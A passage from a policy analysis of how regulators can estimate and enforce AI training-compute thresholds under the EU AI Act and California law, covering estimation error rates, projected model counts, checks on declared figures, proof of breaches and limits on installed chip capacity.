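| Confidence required | 5 × 10^25 (below the line) | Just under 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 (above the line) | 4 × 10^26 |
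|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 10% | 46% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 1% | 13% | 51% |

If the authority requires 50% confidence that a developer exceeded the compute limit before accusing it, it will wrongly accuse about one in eight developers that used half the limit. If it requires 99% confidence, it will almost never accuse those developers, but it will miss seven out of eight runs that used twice the limit and about half of those that used four times the limit.

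Changing the confidence level reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better estimate. An authority that required 99% confidence would catch 69% of runs at twice the threshold with an error factor of 1.5, and nearly all of them with a factor of 1.24. Achieving either factor requires knowing the run share and the utilization, so in practice the improvement has to come from records.

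The buffer that Baker and colleagues propose for international agreements also makes false accusations less likely. A state that kept its runs below half of an agreed limit would face a 12% chance of a false accusation at the 50% level, compared with 50% if its runs reached the limit. However, honest states would give up half of the compute they negotiated for.

### How many models are near the lines

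These error rates matter more if many models come near a threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, counting from xAI's Grok-3, the first such model in its database. The middle projection was about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The projection for the start of 2027 was about 10 in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in an optimistic one.

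The same projection, which is based on the largest runs growing 4.6-fold a year, gives a rough idea of how many models are near the threshold. If the rest of the distribution grew at the same rate, the 10 models expected above 10^26 by the start of 2026 would correspond to about 10 above 4.6 × 10^26 a year later. The other 20 of the 30 models expected above 10^26 by then would lie between the two values. The number above 10^26 was projected to double to about 60 during 2027, which by the same reasoning implies about 30 models between 2.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 at the start of that year.

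So around 50 models would be within a factor of 4.6 of California's line. If they are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, an authority with the 2.6-factor estimate would make roughly these mistakes:

| Confidence required | Developers falsely accused (of 30) | Runs missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0 | 16 |

Probably fewer models than expected have exceeded the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and more have fallen just below it. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Many leading models may therefore be close to the threshold, where outside estimates are least useful.

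Epoch AI's counts also leave some models out. They treat a model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once, and they cover only publicly known models. Regulators might have to deal with more models than these. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models that companies never release. The European Commission gives the example of a model that a company uses internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

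The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is difficult to enforce because of the number of models above it. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 such models. The largest runs are now far enough above the threshold for a rough estimate to be sufficient, but a growing number of mid-sized runs are too close to it for that.

Raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would leave fewer models to examine but would also put the threshold at the leading models' level of compute. They also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Somebody would then have to estimate that run's compute, and if the estimate were off by a factor of 3, the threshold would be too for every developer. Leading laboratories would also have a reason to disclose their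 figures selectively.

### Choosing whom to question

An authority can act on weak evidence if it is only deciding which developers to question. If it asked about every run with at least a 10% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, it would miss fewer than 1% of runs at twice that threshold. It would also question about half of the developers whose runs used half the threshold amount, but answering a letter takes little effort.

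Physical observation is already precise enough to identify which companies could train a model above a compute threshold. Few companies have the chips for a run above 10^25 FLOP within a few months, and estimates of company capacity are accurate to within a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues propose a database of large clusters, drawn from public reports, compulsory disclosure and records of large chip sales. They would use satellite images and energy monitoring mostly for operators already under suspicion. Such a database is most valuable for finding unknown operators.

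The EU's procedure also allows for the objection that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer above the threshold can present benchmark results to argue that its model is unremarkable, and the European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it. An estimation error near 10^25 FLOP is therefore less serious than it would be if classification depended on compute alone. However, the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it judges such arguments, so the amount of compute still matters above the threshold.

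### Checking a declared figure

An authority can check a developer's declared total against another estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than a factor of 10 between a developer's operation count and its hardware count would be evidence of non-compliance. The authority could also make its own estimate, for example from the energy used in training, which the AI Act requires developers to document.

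The two methods normally agree within a factor of 2, so a factor of 10 is a lot to tolerate between two counts by the same developer. Checking for a gap that large would catch a serious error, such as using all of Beam's parameters instead of only the active ones, but it would not catch a developer that lowered both counts together.

If an authority applied the same tenfold tolerance to its own estimate, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and declare 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold and within the tolerance. California's threshold is also ten times the EU's, so the tolerance is as large as the difference between the two.

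With a smaller gap, the authority would catch more false declarations but also raise more false alarms. The next table assumes that the authority's estimate has an error factor of 2.6 and that a dishonest developer declares a fifth of its true total.

| The authority responds if its estimate exceeds the declared total by | Honest developers affected | Dishonest developers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 94% |
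| 3 times | 3% | 81% |
| 5 times | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10 times | 0.005% | 12% |

A tenfold gap is reasonable evidence against a developer, because an honest one would almost never produce it. But it is too large a gap to require before a first inquiry, since an authority could ask for an explanation at a threefold gap and still question only about 3% of honest developers.

Cloud companies could provide a more independent check, but a limited one. Erben and colleagues note that a customer's total compute, estimated from the chips it rents, is only an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the AI Office would need another government's help to get the data. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary check, in which developers ask their cloud company for the data to prove they have complied.

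### Proving a breach

To fine a developer for failing to notify, the Commission would have to show that a particular model crossed 10^25 FLOP. If a large run took place at the 200-megawatt site, the estimate is far enough above that line to satisfy almost any standard of proof about the amount of computing. But it doesn't identify the model. The developer could reply that the site had trained several smaller models, or that much of the work was experiments, which the guidelines exclude. The Commission couldn't refute either claim with satellite images or electricity bills.

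The 30% margin makes the threshold harder to enforce when a developer's estimate is close to it. A developer that carefully estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP and turned out to be slightly wrong did what the guidelines asked. The European Commission would have a stronger case if the true total were well above 1.3 times the estimate, or if the developer had no record of how it reached the figure, since the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions.

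Those who favour records have the better argument here, because the AI Office can demand the logs, the number of tokens and the model's design without first proving its suspicion. An outside estimate would then help to show if the documents were incomplete. For 99% confidence that the same site had crossed California's threshold, the middle estimate would need to be 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 2.8 times the estimate in the example.

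Inspectors under a treaty between rivals might not be able to demand internal documents, so they would have to rely much more on physical evidence. An enforceable limit would then have to either tolerate violations several times its size or come with the kind of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Proving that no large run took place

An authority can show that an operator stayed below a threshold if the upper bound calculated from the operator's chip count is below it. This bound assumes that every chip ran at full speed, in its fastest number format, for the whole period.

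This calculation clears only small operators. Over a year, the 110,000 H100s in the example could perform at most 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 or 6.9 × 10^27 in 8 bits, which is 34 or 69 times California's threshold. The calculation would clear an H100 site for a full year only if it draws no more than about 6 megawatts when the chips can only train in BF16, or about 3 megawatts when they can use 8 bits. For GB200s training in 4 bits, the limit is about 0.8 megawatts.

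All these limits are a tenth as large for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Thirty-two Blackwell chips, less than half of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, could in theory reach that threshold in a year of 4-bit training, so a regulator that wanted certainty would have to look at almost every organisation that owned a rack.

The bound is tighter over a shorter period. If the authority knows a site opened three months ago, it can clear that site even if it is four times as large. It could also assume a maximum utilization of 60%, the top of the usual range, and clear sites 1.7 times as large, but the result would depend on a judgement about what good engineers can achieve.

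A secret run of 10^26 FLOP is hard to rule out at a large company because it would use so little of the company's capacity. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP in a year at full 8-bit speed. To prove that the company hadn't made such a run, an inspector would have to account for all but 0.1% of that capacity, or all but 0.23% if a hidden run could reach only 40% utilization. No meter or sampling method described so far is nearly that precise. At the single 200-megawatt site, by comparison, the inspector could leave about 3% of the 16-bit capacity unexplained, or 1.5% of the 8-bit capacity.

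A bound on one site also excludes the operator's chips at other sites, and Epoch AI's dataset of sites covers only about half of the world's working AI compute.

### Limits on capacity

A law could avoid most of these conversions by setting its limit on installed computing speed, which doesn't depend on run share, run length or utilization. The US order of 2023, since revoked, did this alongside its threshold for models. According to Erben and colleagues, it required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s.

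The number of chips that this allows depends on the number format:

| Chip | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s in BF16 | In 8 bits | In 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Under the example's assumptions about cooling and other equipment, 101,000 H100s need about 184 megawatts of facility power, and 10,000 GB200s need 26. A rule that doesn't name a number format could therefore apply to sites of very different sizes, depending on how a company reads it. If the rule means the fastest format the chips support, it covers more sites with each new generation of chips.

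Once the number format is fixed, outsiders can judge compliance fairly well. The 200-megawatt site has an estimated speed of 1.09 × 10^20 FLOP/s in BF16, with an error factor of 1.21 from converting power to chips. This gives a 76% chance that the site is above the limit, which is too close to call. In 8-bit format, its speed is more than twice the limit, so there is no real doubt that it is above. In general, the authority could be 99% sure about any site more than about 30% above or below the limit, whereas an estimate of one model's training compute has to differ from its threshold by a factor of 3.9 to give the same confidence.

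Physical observation is most useful to a regulator for enforcing a limit on computing capacity. Such a limit also suits those who think the training compute of a single model is now a much less meaningful measure, because it covers the chips that run experiments, generate synthetic data and serve users as well as those used for the final training run. It therefore also applies to companies that only serve customers and have never trained a large model.

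Erben and colleagues also consider a limit on the cost of training, and put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. A cost limit would be harder to apply, because the same model could be above it for one developer and below it for another with a better contract. At 40% utilization in BF16, $7 million pays for 5 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at $2 an hour, but only 2.2 × 10^24 at the $4.50 an hour implied by Google's contract with SpaceX.

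The main weakness of a capacity limit is that companies choose where to put their chips. A developer could build two sites of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, connect them with fast fibre-optic links and train one model on both, without either site exceeding the limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all the chips a company owns or rents, which the authority couldn't count without seeing rental contracts.
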